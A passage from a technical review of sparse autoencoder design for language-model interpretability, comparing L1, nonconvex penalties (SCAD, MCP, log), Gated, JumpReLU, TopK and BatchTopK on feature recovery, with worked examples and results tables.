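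Shrinkage noise is the missing part r in the derivation above. When the active directions are nearly perpendicular, r has length about λ√k, where k is the number of active features. An inactive latent turns on when its overlap with r exceeds λ, and a wide dictionary has thousands of inactive latents that might meet this condition.

In an SAE, the variables in these results correspond to latents, and the observations correspond to the dimensions of the activation vector. SAE codes are much sparser than the simulation with 200 true variables, so a closer match is another simulation by Su and colleagues, with 18 true variables among 1,000 and 250 observations. Without noise, the lasso path recovered the true variables perfectly in 75% of trials, and by the point where it had selected all of them, an average of 1.7% of its selections were false. With noise, that average rose to 13.4%.

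Even these figures somewhat favour the lasso, because they come from the point on each path that is best for finding every true variable. An SAE uses the same λ for every input, so λ will be too high for some inputs and too low for others. However, non-negative codes roughly halve the number of irrelevant directions that could be wrongly selected.

### Do language-model dictionaries violate the condition?

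Whether a dictionary satisfies the irrepresentable condition depends on which features are active. With a single active feature, the condition always holds unless the dictionary contains an exact duplicate of that feature. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that overcomplete dictionaries for language models, those with more latents than dimensions, "necessarily" violate the condition. The paper uses this claim to motivate a new design with a modified penalty.

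A weaker claim is true for signed codes. Every overcomplete dictionary without parallel directions has some combination of active features that violates the condition. Such a dictionary contains linearly dependent directions. In a smallest possible dependent set, some weighted sum of the directions equals zero. The direction with the smallest weight in absolute value is therefore an exact weighted sum of the others, with weights of at least 1 in absolute value. If the others are active with signs that match these weights, the weights multiplied by the signs add up to at least 2.

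For non-negative codes, even the weaker claim can fail. Three directions at 120° in a plane form an overcomplete dictionary. When any two are active, the third equals minus their sum, so its coefficients in terms of them total −2 and it stays off. The case with all three active is the ambiguous one described earlier. Dictionaries with many times more latents than dimensions almost certainly have some combinations for which L1 selects the wrong latents. The practical effect depends on how often those combinations occur in real text.

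Chaudhry and colleagues note that the active set changes with every token, but they base their argument for a violation on how similar the directions are. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia 70M. In TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents, the coherence (the largest similarity between any two directions) was 0.989. In TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.000 to three decimal places, so some latents were practically duplicates.

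High coherence makes violations more likely but doesn't guarantee them. If every pair of directions had a similarity of exactly 0.9, the total for an inactive latent would be 0.9k/(1 + 0.9(k − 1)), which is below 1 for any number of active features k, so the condition would hold on every input. For k = 16, however, the total would be 0.993, close enough to 1 that a small amount of noise could activate the wrong latents.

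Near-duplicates create a similar risk. Suppose an active feature has an inactive near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.989, and a second active feature, perpendicular to the first, has a similarity of 0.02 with the duplicate. These similarities add up to 1.009, and the duplicate comes on with a strength of about 0.42λ. This mistake may not matter much if the two latents mean almost the same thing, but it would still complicate any count of how often the feature occurs.

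*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), however, says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the sparse code is recoverable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. It describes a workaround in which the language model is fine-tuned together with the SAE while the dictionary's directions are pushed towards being perpendicular. This should make the features easier to recover, but they will be features of the modified model and may differ from those of the original.

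### Worst-case guarantees and typical cases

Coherence does give a simple guarantee that covers every combination of k active features. If μ is the coherence, an inactive direction's similarities with the active ones add up to at most kμ, and overlap among the active directions can increase the total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The irrepresentable condition therefore holds whenever (2k − 1)μ is below 1, or equivalently when

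k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

A sharper version, which goes back to Tropp (2004), adds up the actual similarities instead of assuming they all equal μ. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to guarantee recovery by orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that picks latents one at a time.

At a coherence of 0.989, the limit is 1.006, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. The SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Pythia had L0 values from about 16 to 128. Better training could not raise the limit enough to cover these values, because any 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.041, which gives a limit of 12 active latents.

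A worst-case guarantee has to allow for an inactive direction that leans towards every active one at once. In most cases some of its similarities are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel out. If the directions are random, the total for an inactive latent is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of √(k/(m − k)), where m is the number of dimensions. For 32 active features in 512 dimensions this is 0.26, so a total above 1 would be nearly a four-sigma event. With n latents in the dictionary, the largest total is around √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Requiring it to be below 1 leads to the threshold that Wainwright proved for random Gaussian data, which in the notation used here is

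m > 2k ln(n − k) + k + 1.

Above this threshold, the lasso recovers the right support with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows, provided that the features are strong enough and λ is suitable. Well below it, the probability approaches zero. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the different limits are:

| Basis for the limit | Largest number of active features |
|---|---|
| Worst case, coherence of the trained TopK dictionary (0.989) | 1 |
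| Worst case, random directions (coherence about 0.23) | 2 |
| Worst case, lowest possible coherence (0.041) | 12 |
| Typical case, random directions | 28 |

The typical-case limit is 14 times the worst-case limit for the same random dictionary. An L0 of 16 is well below it and an L0 of 32 is close to it, but at an L0 of 128, errors would almost always occur even with random directions. The limit is higher for larger models. For the 131,072 latents and 4,096 dimensions that Chaudhry and colleagues used with Llama, it is about 166, which is above every L0 they tested. These comparisons are rough because L0 counts the latents in a code, and the number of active features is unknown.

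Real dictionaries are also unlikely to behave like random ones. Related concepts may well have similar directions, and they often appear in the same text. An inactive latent for a related concept could then overlap with many of the active features at once, which is improbable when directions are random. The threshold for random dictionaries is therefore probably optimistic, though the theory behind it doesn't establish by how much. One could test this directly by taking the active latents on each of many tokens and computing the totals for all the other latents, but the result would still depend on how well the learned dictionary matches the network's features.

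Perfect selection may also be too strict a standard. Zhang and Huang replace the irrepresentable condition with the requirement that no small group of variables is nearly linearly dependent. They show that the lasso then selects a number of variables proportional to the number of relevant ones, including every variable with a weight above a certain threshold. If the irrelevant variables have weights of exactly zero, the lasso selects at most 2 + 4C times as many variables as are relevant, where C is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues allowed for such groups.

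Near-duplicate latents make this result useless for SAEs. It would otherwise guarantee that strong features always appear in the code and that the number of false ones is limited. Two latents with a similarity of 0.989 have eigenvalues of 1.989 and 0.011, so C is at least 181 and the limit is more than 700 times the number of relevant latents. With 32 active features, the limit is larger than the whole dictionary.

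### When training also has to find the dictionary

These results all assume a known dictionary and an algorithm that finds the exact minimum of the objective. An SAE has to learn its dictionary, and its encoder only approximates the best code. The optimiser can also move a false direction such as d₃ during training if doing so lowers the average objective.

Less theory exists for the harder problem of learning the dictionary from data. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) gave conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective, which means that no small change to the dictionary lowers the total strength needed to reproduce the data. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, improved these into a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary. They show that when signals are random combinations of the true directions, the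 true dictionary can be a local minimum even with on the order of 1/μ² active features per signal, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. The worst-case guarantee for a known dictionary allows only on the order of 1/μ. The number of signals needed for learning grows only as K log K for a dictionary of K directions.

This is encouraging, but it applies only to square dictionaries, which have as many directions as dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition. Also, a local minimum at the true dictionary implies only that training would tend to stay there if it started close enough. There may be other local minima with the wrong directions, and training from a random start could end up in one of them.

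## Do nonconvex penalties avoid these errors in theory?

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, and the false selections that result from it, because its slope is constant. Raising an activation from 9 to 10 adds as much penalty as raising it from 0 to 1, so even the strongest latents end up below the values that would best reconstruct the input. A nonconvex penalty rises steeply near zero, which keeps weak activations out of the code, and then levels off, so it doesn't shrink strong ones.

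### Three demands on a penalty

In 2001, Fan and Li, in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, asked three things of a penalty:

- Near-unbiasedness: large coefficients should keep nearly their full size.
- Sparsity: small estimates should become exactly zero.
- Continuity: a small change in the data should cause only a small change in the estimates.

L1 biases large coefficients, and counting active variables makes the estimates jump. Fan and Li proposed the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty, or SCAD, to meet all three demands. The minimax concave penalty, or MCP, which Zhang (2010) introduced in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, has the same aim and a simpler formula. For one latent with strength h ≥ 0, they are:

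| Penalty | Range of h | Cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAD | up to λ | λh | λ |
| SCAD | λ to aλ | (2aλh − h² − λ²)/(2(a − 1)) | (aλ − h)/(a − 1) |
| SCAD | above aλ | (a + 1)λ²/2 | 0 |
| MCP | up to γλ | λh − h²/(2γ) | λ − h/γ |
| MCP | above γλ | γλ²/2 | 0 |

The constant a must be above 2 (3.7 is a common choice), and γ must be above 1 for the thresholding rule below. Both penalties start with the same slope as L1 and end up flat, so an active latent above a certain strength adds a fixed penalty, as it would under counting. Among all penalties that start at slope λ and are flat beyond γλ, MCP has the smallest maximum concavity, 1/γ, which is the fastest rate at which its slope falls. Zhang chose it because a penalty that bends gently is less likely to make the whole objective nonconvex. A very large γ turns MCP into L1, and a γ close to zero makes it resemble counting.

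The log penalty, λ·log(h + ε), also flattens as h grows, but its slope, λ/(h + ε), never reaches zero. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each active latent, however strongly it activates.

Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, instead kept the problem convex. The adaptive lasso starts from a rough estimate of each latent's strength, then applies an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent, λ·Σwⱼ|hⱼ|, where wⱼ is 1 divided by some positive power of the rough estimate. The weight is therefore low for latents that looked strong at first and high for latents that looked weak.

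### What each penalty does to a single feature

If a feature has true strength m and a direction perpendicular to all the others, its best nonzero strength h leaves a gap, m − h, equal to the slope of the penalty at h. For MCP this means m − h = λ − h/γ, which gives

h = γ(m − λ)/(γ − 1) when m is between λ and γλ, and h = m above that.

The same reasoning gives the other rules. With λ = 1, they turn inputs of 1.5, 2 and 5 into the following strengths:

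| Penalty | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (soft thresholding) | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Adaptive lasso, weight = 1/input | 0.83 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Log penalty, ε = 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 4.83 |
| L0 (hard thresholding) | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

All the alternatives do much better than L1 for the strong feature. For weaker features the advantage varies, and SCAD has no advantage over L1 for inputs up to 2λ. Every penalty in the table would reduce an input of 0.8 to zero. L0 would also reduce an input of 1.2 to zero, while L1 would keep it at 0.2. This is because activating a latent for an input of size m reduces the error by ½m², which exceeds the L0 penalty of 1 only when m is above 1.41.

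The main practical advantage of nonconvex penalties is that a single value of λ can both select the right number of variables and estimate their weights accurately. Du (2025), in *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood*, simulated a regression with 200 observations and 1,000 variables, ten of which had a true weight of 1. The lasso's weights were most accurate at λ = 0.12, where it selected far more than ten variables. It selected the right number only above λ = 0.35, where shrinkage had made the weights much less accurate. SCAD and MCP could select the right number without this loss of accuracy.

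### The oracle property

An estimator has the oracle property if, as the amount of data grows, it performs as well as if we had known in advance which true weights are nonzero. The probability that it sets the irrelevant weights to exactly zero approaches 1, and the distribution of its errors in the remaining weights approaches that of an unpenalised fit on the right variables.

Fan and Li proved that SCAD has the oracle property for suitable choices of λ, and conjectured that the lasso does not. Zou found cases in which the lasso keeps selecting the wrong variables no matter how much data is available, and proved that the adaptive lasso has the oracle property. *Smoothly clipped absolute deviation on high dimensions* extended the result for SCAD to problems with many more variables than observations.

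The conditions for the best code show why a flat penalty helps with selection. Under L1, every active direction must have an inner product of λ with r, the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct. Under MCP or SCAD, the inner product only has to equal the slope of the penalty at that latent's strength. If x is an exact sum of features that are all strong enough to be on the flat part of the penalty, each slope is zero, and the true code satisfies the conditions with r = 0. Every inactive direction then also has an inner product of zero with r, however much it overlaps with the active ones, so the irrepresentable condition, which limited those overlaps, is no longer needed.

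Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, turned this idea into a theorem for noisy regression. With high probability, the objective has only one stationary point (a solution that no small step can improve to first order), and this point is the unpenalised fit on the true support. The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The predictors and the noise have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.
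- The number of observations is at least a constant times k·log p, for k relevant variables out of p.
- The maximum concavity of the penalty, which is 1/γ for MCP and 1/(a − 1) for SCAD, is below the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix.
- For the relevant variables, the inverse of the sample covariance matrix has bounded row sums.
- λ is large enough to exceed the effect of noise, and every relevant weight is larger than λ(γ + c) plus a further allowance for noise, where c is the bound on the row sums.

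The penalty must also become completely flat. The log penalty doesn't, so Loh and Wainwright still need a version of the irrepresentable condition for it.

The eigenvalue assumption is a serious obstacle for sparse autoencoders. With near-duplicate latents like those in Chaudhry and colleagues' dictionaries, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.011, so γ has to be above 91. The theorem then covers only features stronger than 91λ. Such a penalty is also close to L1 at ordinary strengths, since its slope at a strength of 10λ is still 0.89λ, compared with λ for L1. These results apply only approximately to a dictionary, which is fixed, because the theorem assumes randomly drawn predictors. Loh and Wainwright found in simulations that nonconvex penalties often select the right variables even when the eigenvalue assumption fails.

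Simulations with less extreme overlap favour the nonconvex penalties by a wide margin. Zhang generated 300 observations of 200 correlated variables and used the same λ for each method. The relevant weights were about 2.7λ, roughly where MCP became flat. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each method selected exactly the right variables:

| Relevant variables | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
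| 10 | 45% | 71% | 77% |
| 20 | 9% | 62% | 87% |
| 40 | 0% | 27% | 81% |

Choosing the best λ for each method in hindsight raised the figures for 40 variables to only 1% for the lasso, 45% for SCAD and 83% for MCP. The lasso's failures grow with the number of relevant variables, as one would expect if they are caused by the signal that shrinkage leaves unexplained.

This test had fewer variables than observations, unlike an overcomplete dictionary. Zhang (2008), in *Discussion*, reported a case with 300 variables, 15 of them relevant, and only 100 observations. The lasso never selected exactly the right variables in 1,000 trials and made about eight selection errors per trial. MCP selected exactly the right variables in 86% of trials.

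### The three directions again

In the earlier example, d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, d₃ has a similarity of 0.6 with each, and x = d₁ + d₂. L1 wrongly activates d₃ at every λ below 1.2, and above that the code is empty.

Under MCP, the true code is a stationary point whenever γλ is below 1, because both features have strength 1, which is then on the flat part of the penalty. With γ = 7 and λ = 0.1, the recovered strengths are exactly 1, 1 and 0, compared with 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071 under L1. The smallest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix is 0.15, which is more than 1/γ = 1/7, so the objective is still strictly convex and has no other stationary point.

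The adaptive lasso's result depends on the rough estimate it starts from. If that estimate is the L1 code at λ = 0.1, the false latent gets a weight of 14 and the true ones each get 1.17, so a second round at the same λ removes the false latent and gives the true ones strengths of 0.883. If it is the L1 code at λ = 1, which contains only d₃, the weights for d₁ and d₂ are infinite and the second round cannot recover them.

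An L0 penalty can also select the wrong feature. Let p be the penalty per active latent. The true code reconstructs x perfectly, so its loss is 2p. Using d₃ alone, at its best strength of 1.2, leaves an error of 0.28, so its loss is 0.28 + p. The single false feature therefore has the lowest loss when p is between 0.28 and 0.72. Above 0.72, the empty code does. At p = 0.4, feature 1 or feature 2 would be identified correctly if it appeared alone, but when both appear, d₃ replaces them.

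Unlike the error under L1, this one disappears when the features are strong enough. Doubling both strengths quadruples the critical penalty weight, to 1.12. But in the earlier case where d₃ lies in the same plane as d₁ and d₂, the error remains at any strength because the true code isn't the sparsest one.

### Local minima and sudden jumps

The usual objection to nonconvex penalties is that a search may stop at a local minimum, a code that is merely better than its neighbours. In the example with three directions, when γ = 1.5 and λ = 0.65, both the true code and the code with d₃ alone are local minima. Coordinate descent, a standard algorithm that adjusts one latent at a time, reaches the true code if it starts from zero and updates d₁ and d₂ first. If it updates d₃ first, it stops at the false code with d₃ alone. The false code has the lower objective value, 0.597 against 0.634, so finding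 the global minimum would also give the wrong answer.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinate Descent for MCP/SCAD Penalized Least Squares Converges Linearly*, prove that coordinate descent quickly approaches a stationary point if its steps accumulate around some point, but not that this stationary point is the best one. Fitting can still be slow in practice. In Du's simulation, it took 86 seconds with SCAD and 92 with MCP, compared with 31 for the lasso.

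A good starting point may make the choice among local minima matter less. In *Optimal computational and statistical rates of convergence for sparse nonconvex learning problems*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2013) begin with a λ so high that the code is empty, lower it in steps, and start each search from the previous solution. They prove that this finds the right support if the features are strong enough, and that the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the required precision. In the example with γ = 1.5, the procedure would select d₃ first and still have it selected at λ = 0.65. But once λ fell below 0.28, d₁ and d₂ would become active and coordinate descent would move to the true code.

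This strategy has limits even in ideal conditions. Morita, Ricci-Tersenghi and Ohzeki (2026), in *Phase transition in compressed sensing using log-sum penalty and adaptive smoothing*, studied noise-free signals measured along random directions, using a log penalty that becomes more sharply curved as the search progresses. This method recovered signals from fewer measurements than L1 needs. When 20% of the unknowns were nonzero, it was enough to have 60% as many measurements as unknowns. At 38%, the correct answer was still a stable solution, but a search starting from zero reached a wrong one.

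Discontinuity is a related problem. Under an L0 penalty of 1, an input of 1.41 gives zero and an input of 1.42 gives 1.42, so a little noise can switch a latent fully on or off. Morita and colleagues explain that the log penalty avoids such jumps only if ε is at least √λ. MCP avoids them for a single feature if γ is above 1, but it still magnifies noise for inputs between λ and γλ, by a factor of 1.5 when γ = 3 and 11 when γ = 1.1. Overlap between features makes continuity harder to achieve. Zhang shows that, for a fixed set of variables, the solution changes smoothly with the data only if the penalty's concavity is below the smallest eigenvalue for that set. For the three directions together, γ must be above 6.6.

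### Weak features near the detection limit

Leeb and Pötscher (2007) argue in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* that the oracle property reveals little about weights that are small for the amount of data available. The property describes what happens when the true weights stay fixed and the data grow without limit.

Their model is an estimator that Hodges devised in the 1950s. To estimate the mean of n observations with standard deviation 1, it returns the sample mean if its absolute value exceeds n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. With 10,000 observations, the threshold is 0.1 and the standard error of the sample mean is 0.01. Suppose the true mean is 0.05. We could almost certainly tell from the sample mean that it isn't zero, but Hodges' estimator nearly always returns zero, and its squared error is about 25 times as large as the sample mean's.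 With more than 160,000 observations, the threshold falls below 0.05, but the same problem then affects smaller means, and the errors are larger relative to the standard error.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that, for every estimator that reliably identifies the zero weights in large samples, the worst-case squared error relative to that of ordinary least squares grows without limit as the sample grows. They also repeated a simulation that Fan and Li had used to support SCAD, with eight variables of which three had clearly nonzero weights. When they gave small weights to the other five, SCAD's worst-case error was about 2 times that of least squares with 60 observations and about 3 times with 960. SCAD did well when each weight was either very close to zero or large, and badly when some weights were in between. Tuning it to give sparser answers increased its worst-case error.

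Where the worst case occurs matters more for interpretability than how bad it is. The oracle property holds in a limit that a single code never reaches, because an activation vector has a fixed number of dimensions. The theory still predicts that sparse methods do worst on features that are neither negligible nor clearly visible.

Comparisons of prediction accuracy show a similar pattern. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance explained by the true variables divided by the variance of the noise. Best-subset selection, the regression counterpart of L0, predicted better than the lasso when this ratio was high and worse when it was low. In one set of simulations, the two methods predicted equally well at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations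 and 10 variables, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations and 100 variables. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 observations, best-subset selection often did not predict better than the lasso even at a ratio of 6, the highest tested, although this may be partly because the solver had only three minutes for each subset size.

The table of thresholding rules shows why. Suppose that noise alone produces an input of 1.5. L0 keeps all of it, for a squared error of 2.25, while L1 reduces it to 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If the input instead comes from a real feature of strength 1.5, L0 makes no error and L1 makes a squared error of 1. Shrinkage therefore reduces the error from false selections but adds error to real features, so it helps overall when false selections are common.

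*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) adds that best-subset selection searches aggressively for the variables that best fit the data, including its noise. When no variable is relevant, it picks the worst-predicting subset of the allowed size. The paper proposes both limiting the number of active variables and shrinking their weights. The best amount of extra shrinkage was close to zero at high signal-to-noise ratios, but some was essential at low ratios. In the study by Hastie and colleagues, the relaxed lasso performed best overall. It averages the lasso's weights with refitted ones and adjusts the mixture to the data.

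These results concern prediction, so they do not show that L1 is better at finding weak features. Hastie and colleagues caution that the methods might rank differently if they were compared on support recovery. Mazumder and colleagues do not make selecting the correct variables a goal, because it may be statistically impossible when the noise is strong.

A high signal-to-noise ratio for the whole activation vector also doesn't guarantee that weak features will be recovered. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the rest is noise, the ratio is 4, but the strongest features may account for most of the explained variance. Each weak feature has to stand out from the noise by itself. If the noise has standard deviation σ along every direction, the largest input it produces among 4,096 inactive latents is about σ√(2 ln 4096), or 4.1σ. To keep nearly all false latents off, λ has to be around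 this level under L1, SCAD or MCP, and features weaker than 4.1σ will mostly disappear. MCP with γ = 3 restores full strength only above about 12σ. Likewise, in Wang and colleagues' error bound, the penalty doesn't bias large coefficients, but small ones still contribute an error proportional to λ.

Nonconvex penalties can indirectly help recover weak features, because strong features no longer leave a residual that activates false latents. But a weak feature can still be lost if it overlaps with a strong one. In the earlier example, two perpendicular features of strength 1.3 each have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature of strength 3 that lies between them. Under an L0 penalty, either weak feature would be recovered on its own with a penalty of up to 0.845 per active latent. When all three features are active, the strong feature's latent can account for so much of the weak features' contribution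 that both are lost once the penalty exceeds 0.24.

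## What do the replacements for L1 in sparse autoencoders change?

Most replacements for the L1 penalty use a selection rule already known in statistics, so statistical theory predicts fairly well which errors each design should remove. It predicts less well how much removing them helps, because an SAE must also learn its dictionary and must choose its latents in a single encoder pass.

### Penalties that level off

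The simplest change keeps the ReLU encoder and replaces L1 with a smooth penalty whose slope falls as a latent gets stronger. In a 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues discussed tanh, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1, as a response to shrinkage. A forum post, *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, used h/(h + ε), which also levels off at 1. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the log penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) penalised hᵖ and lowered the power p during training, a method called p-annealing.

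A perpendicular feature again shrinks by λ times the slope of the penalty at its strength in the code:

| Cost of a latent with strength h | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(h) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| log(h + 0.1) | 5 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| h/(h + 0.2) | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| h^0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Each penalty needs its own λ, so the useful comparison is how quickly the slope falls within a row. Much like MCP, the tanh penalty resembles L1 for faint activations and hardly affects strong ones. The last two penalties are closer to counting active features.

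The penalty's steep slope near zero makes training harder. It pushes a faint activation to zero even when the feature is present, and a latent that is off gets no gradient to turn it back on. Training got stuck in Karvonen and colleagues' early experiments, so they keep p at 1 for a while and then lower it steadily to 0.2. Because lowering p changes the size of hᵖ, they also adjust λ at each step to keep the total penalty on recent batches constant. This resembles the stepwise search of Wang, Liu and Zhang, but the guarantee for that search assumes a known dictionary.

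Some of the difficulty has causes other than the penalty's shape. Lu and colleagues consider an autoencoder whose decoder can only rescale d known, perpendicular directions. They penalize the decoder's weights instead of fixing its column lengths. They prove that for some inputs the objective has 2ᵈ local minima, both with L1 and with the penalties that level off.

P-annealing can also leave more latents dead. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that about 27% of 4,096 latents were dead with p-annealing on a small Pythia model, compared with roughly 20% for standard ReLU autoencoders of that size.

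### Gated autoencoders: L1 for selection only

A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value g and a magnitude u:

- gᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ
- uᵢ = sᵢwᵢ·(x − b) + eᵢ
- hᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ) if gᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Both numbers use the same direction wᵢ but have separate offsets, and sᵢ is a learned scale. The on-off step has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the gate with two extra terms. In the notation used here, the objective is

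½‖x − Dh‖² + λ·Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ½‖x − D·ReLU(g)‖².

The last term measures how well the gate values, used as a code, reconstruct x, but its gradient does not reach D. The gate is therefore close to an ordinary L1 autoencoder, except that its loss does not train the dictionary it uses. The reported strengths come from u and are not penalized.

This is the counterpart of refitting after the lasso. The gate follows soft thresholding, so it still misses perpendicular features weaker than λ, but the features it selects no longer shrink. Like L1, the gate can also select the wrong features. In the example with x = d₁ + d₂ and an overlapping third direction d₃, the best gate at λ = 1 opens only for d₃.

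The separation also affects what the dictionary learns. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the last term update the decoder, performance fell, which suggests that learning from shrunken strengths makes the dictionary worse. The last term increases the computation in each training step by up to 50%.

### JumpReLU: a learned cut-off for each latent

The two offsets in a Gated SAE amount to a cut-off. The gate closes when wᵢ·(x − b) = −cᵢ, and at that point the magnitude is eᵢ − sᵢcᵢ, so the latent jumps from zero straight to that value. JumpReLU SAEs learn the cut-off directly. If z is the encoder's output before any thresholding, then

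hᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train this encoder with an L0 penalty equal to λ times the number of active latents. The counterpart in statistics is hard thresholding.

On a single input, the gradient for θᵢ is almost always zero. Averaged over many inputs, though, the objective changes smoothly, because moving the cut-off always moves some inputs across it. The slope of the average objective is

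(S − λ)·q,

where q is the density of inputs whose zᵢ lies exactly at the cut-off, and S is the average reconstruction error that keeping the latent on would save for those inputs. Training estimates this slope from inputs that fall within a narrow window around θᵢ. The cut-off stops moving when S equals λ. For a perpendicular feature without noise, S is ½θ², which gives the usual hard threshold of √(2λ).

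JumpReLU sets activations below the cut-off to zero and does not shrink the rest. This removes faint false activations, but it also removes real occurrences of a feature that are weak. Suppose zᵢ is 1 on two equally common kinds of input. On one kind, the feature is present with strength 1. On the other, it is absent, and zᵢ comes from interference by features that the code already accounts for. Keeping the latent on reduces the error by ½ in the first case and increases it by ½ in the second, so S is zero. The cut-off therefore rises above 1, and the latent misses the real occurrences along with the false ones.

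The L0 penalty trains only the cut-offs, while the encoder's directions and the dictionary learn from reconstruction alone. Unlike L1, the L0 penalty therefore doesn't favour one well-aligned latent over several poorly aligned ones.

### TopK and BatchTopK: a budget instead of a price

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of W(x − b), sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. For perpendicular directions this is best-subset selection with a fixed subset size. There is no λ to shrink the strengths. A latent is active if it is among the k strongest, so the minimum strength it needs changes from input to input.

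Suppose that the directions are perpendicular and the encoder measures every strength correctly. The feature of interest has strength 1 on two inputs. The first is simple, with one other feature of strength 4 and a trace of noise that gives another latent a value of 0.2. The second is complex, with other features of strengths 4, 3 and 2. With an average of three active latents per input, the designs keep the following:

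| Rule | Simple input (4, 1, 0.2) | Complex input (4, 3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 3 | 4, 1, 0.2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| JumpReLU, cut-off 0.5 | 4, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| BatchTopK, k = 3, both inputs in one batch | 4, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

TopK keeps the feature on the simple input and drops it on the complex one, although the feature is equally strong in both. Anyone monitoring the feature's latent would conclude that the feature was absent from the complex input. TopK also activates a latent for noise on the simple input, because it selects a fixed number of latents for every input.

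Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly k latents for every token is probably not ideal. Raising k after training doesn't easily fix this, because they found that reconstruction got substantially worse once k was well above its training value. Training with both k and 4k latents largely solved that problem but made reconstruction slightly less accurate at k.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. This gives the right answer for both inputs in the table, but only because the simple input uses fewer than k activations, which leaves more for the complex one. If the complex input shares a batch with one whose features have strengths 5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, the six largest activations include only its 4 and 3, so the feature of interest disappears again, along with the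 one with strength 2.

This dependence on the batch ends after training. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest activation kept in each batch, average it over many batches, and use the result as the cut-off for every latent. The trained model is then a JumpReLU autoencoder with one shared cut-off, so a feature that is always weaker than the cut-off never appears in the code. The number of active latents still varies between inputs, as intended, and in one of their models it ranged from 1 to more than 80.

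Neither a cut-off nor a budget solves the problem of overlapping directions. For x = d₁ + d₂ in the earlier example, an encoder that measures x along each direction gets 1 for each true latent and 1.2 for the false one. TopK with k = 2 would keep the false latent and only one of the true ones. Any cut-off low enough to keep both true latents would also keep the false one. A learned encoder can do better, within limits.

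### Comparisons of reconstruction

The first comparisons date from 2024 and are history by now. They mostly measured how well each design reconstructed activations at a given L0:

- Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for comparable reconstructions, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.
- TopK beat L1 and was about level with Gated in Gao and colleagues' tests.
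- JumpReLU beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents.
- BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

Bussmann and colleagues also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at every L0 tested. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at two of the three settings.

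Lu and colleagues' comparison from 2025 is less flattering to penalties that level off. One test used artificial data from three subspaces with four dimensions each, and counted how many latents each autoencoder used for a whole subspace. The other tests used activations from a Pythia model and text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a passage:

| Measure | L1 | Log penalty | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
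| Latents used per subspace (4 dimensions each) | 10, 11, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 7 |
| Pythia: reconstruction error | 46.2 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Pythia: active latents | 38.2 | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Embeddings: reconstruction error | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Embeddings: active latents | 61.9 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

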